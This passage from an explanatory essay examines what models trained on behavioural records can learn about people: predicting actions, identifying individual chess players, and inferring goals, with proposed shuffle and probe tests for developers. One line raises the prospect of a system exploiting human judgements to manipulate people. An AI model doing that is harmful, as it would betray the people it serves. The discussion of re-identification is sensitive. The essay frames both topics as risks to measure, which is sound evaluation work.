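*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that people's mistakes can give extra information about what they want, provided their irrationality is modelled correctly. Wrongly assuming that they are rational can give a worse estimate than ignoring their behaviour altogether. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of how human preferences lead to behaviour, so they study how much error in the model such inferences can tolerate. They also note that the inferred preferences don't have to be the true ones if the goal is only to imitate people.

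### Predicting, identifying and attributing

These arguments apply differently to three abilities a model might gain from records of choices: predicting actions, identifying a person, and attributing goals or beliefs.

The log-loss argument makes prediction likely, and the chess models' estimates of skill fit that argument. But mutual information only limits how much a model can gain from a trait, and doesn't guarantee that the model will find the trait. The language models that couldn't combine two facts about invented people's birth years fell well short of an ideal predictor, and in the bank-account experiment much of the gain came from simple counts of events.

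Identification requires more evidence, but it can accumulate across many actions. Picking one player out of 2,844 takes about 11.5 bits. If 100 games provide 2,500 usable moves, each move needs to add less than 0.005 bits on average, about a fifth of the gain from knowing a player's skill in the worked example. Unsurprisingly, then, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify most players from 100 games. Training on single anonymous games rewards a model much less for recognizing individuals, because each game ends before enough evidence has built up. Even if a user number links the games, the model can connect a player's habits to a name only if it has another source that contains the name.

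The theory supports a weaker conclusion about goals and beliefs. A model that predicts where someone is heading will often need an internal variable that functions like a goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on unlabelled records of agents pursuing hidden subgoals in a simple grid world. Linear probes identified the current subgoal with accuracy that rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network.

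This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the agents really were pursuing subgoals and the researchers trained the probes on the correct labels. Human records don't come with such labels, so the researchers who predicted personality from Danish life records needed thousands of questionnaires. A model can contain a variable that predicts Meera's returns without containing anything that shows whether she regrets her purchases, is short of money or enjoys shopping.

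The impossibility result therefore offers little reassurance to a developer worried about manipulation, because it assumes that the observer can predict every action. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise worry about models of how people judge things, and a system can exploit those judgements without knowing what anyone truly wants.

Any ordinary prose that an audit missed could supply the missing assumptions about rationality and the vocabulary for describing people, because writers constantly explain people's actions by their wishes, beliefs and mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested what a model learns from such prose and a click log together.

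### Why a search of the words can't measure this

Keyword lists and topic classifiers examine what a file contains, but all three abilities depend on how its entries relate to one another. Suppose a file holds 30 moves from each of 500 strong and 500 weak players, with each move marked as clean or a blunder. At the rates in the worked example, about 1,800 of the 30,000 moves would be blunders. If the marks were shuffled at random across all the players, the file would still contain the same words in the same quantities, so a keyword list would give the same result. But a player's first 29 marks would no longer help to predict the thirtieth, because the marks would no longer reflect that player's skill.

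Classifiers have the same problem. A good one might usefully flag both files as chess records, but its score wouldn't show how much a model could learn about the players from either file.

Developers could use the shuffled file to estimate how much a model gains from regularities in individual players' behaviour. They would train one model on the original records and another on the shuffled ones, then compare their log loss on new, unshuffled games. To test identification, they could check whether the first model's internal states are more alike for two records by the same person than for records by different people of similar skill.

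Testing for goals requires situations in which two explanations predict different actions. If Meera returns things because she is short of money, she will probably keep a free gift, but if she tires of everything quickly, she may give it away. Developers could give a model a history that points to one explanation, then a history that points to the other, and see whether its prediction about the gift changes. A model that had learned only how often she returns things would make the same prediction in both cases.

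Probes can add evidence from inside the network if researchers check what the probe itself contributes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looked for upcoming moves in the activations of a language model navigating a grid. A large enough probe might compute the route itself, so the researchers compared probes of different sizes. Even a single-layer probe predicted the next move 45.5% of the time before the model began its written reasoning, compared with 25% by chance.

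Armstrong and Mindermann similarly suggest that reading the procedure Alice follows at the poker table might show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. They caution that this works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest. Researchers choose the labels for probes, so a direction they label "regret" because it predicts returns could equally represent a shortage of money. They would need a further test to distinguish the two.
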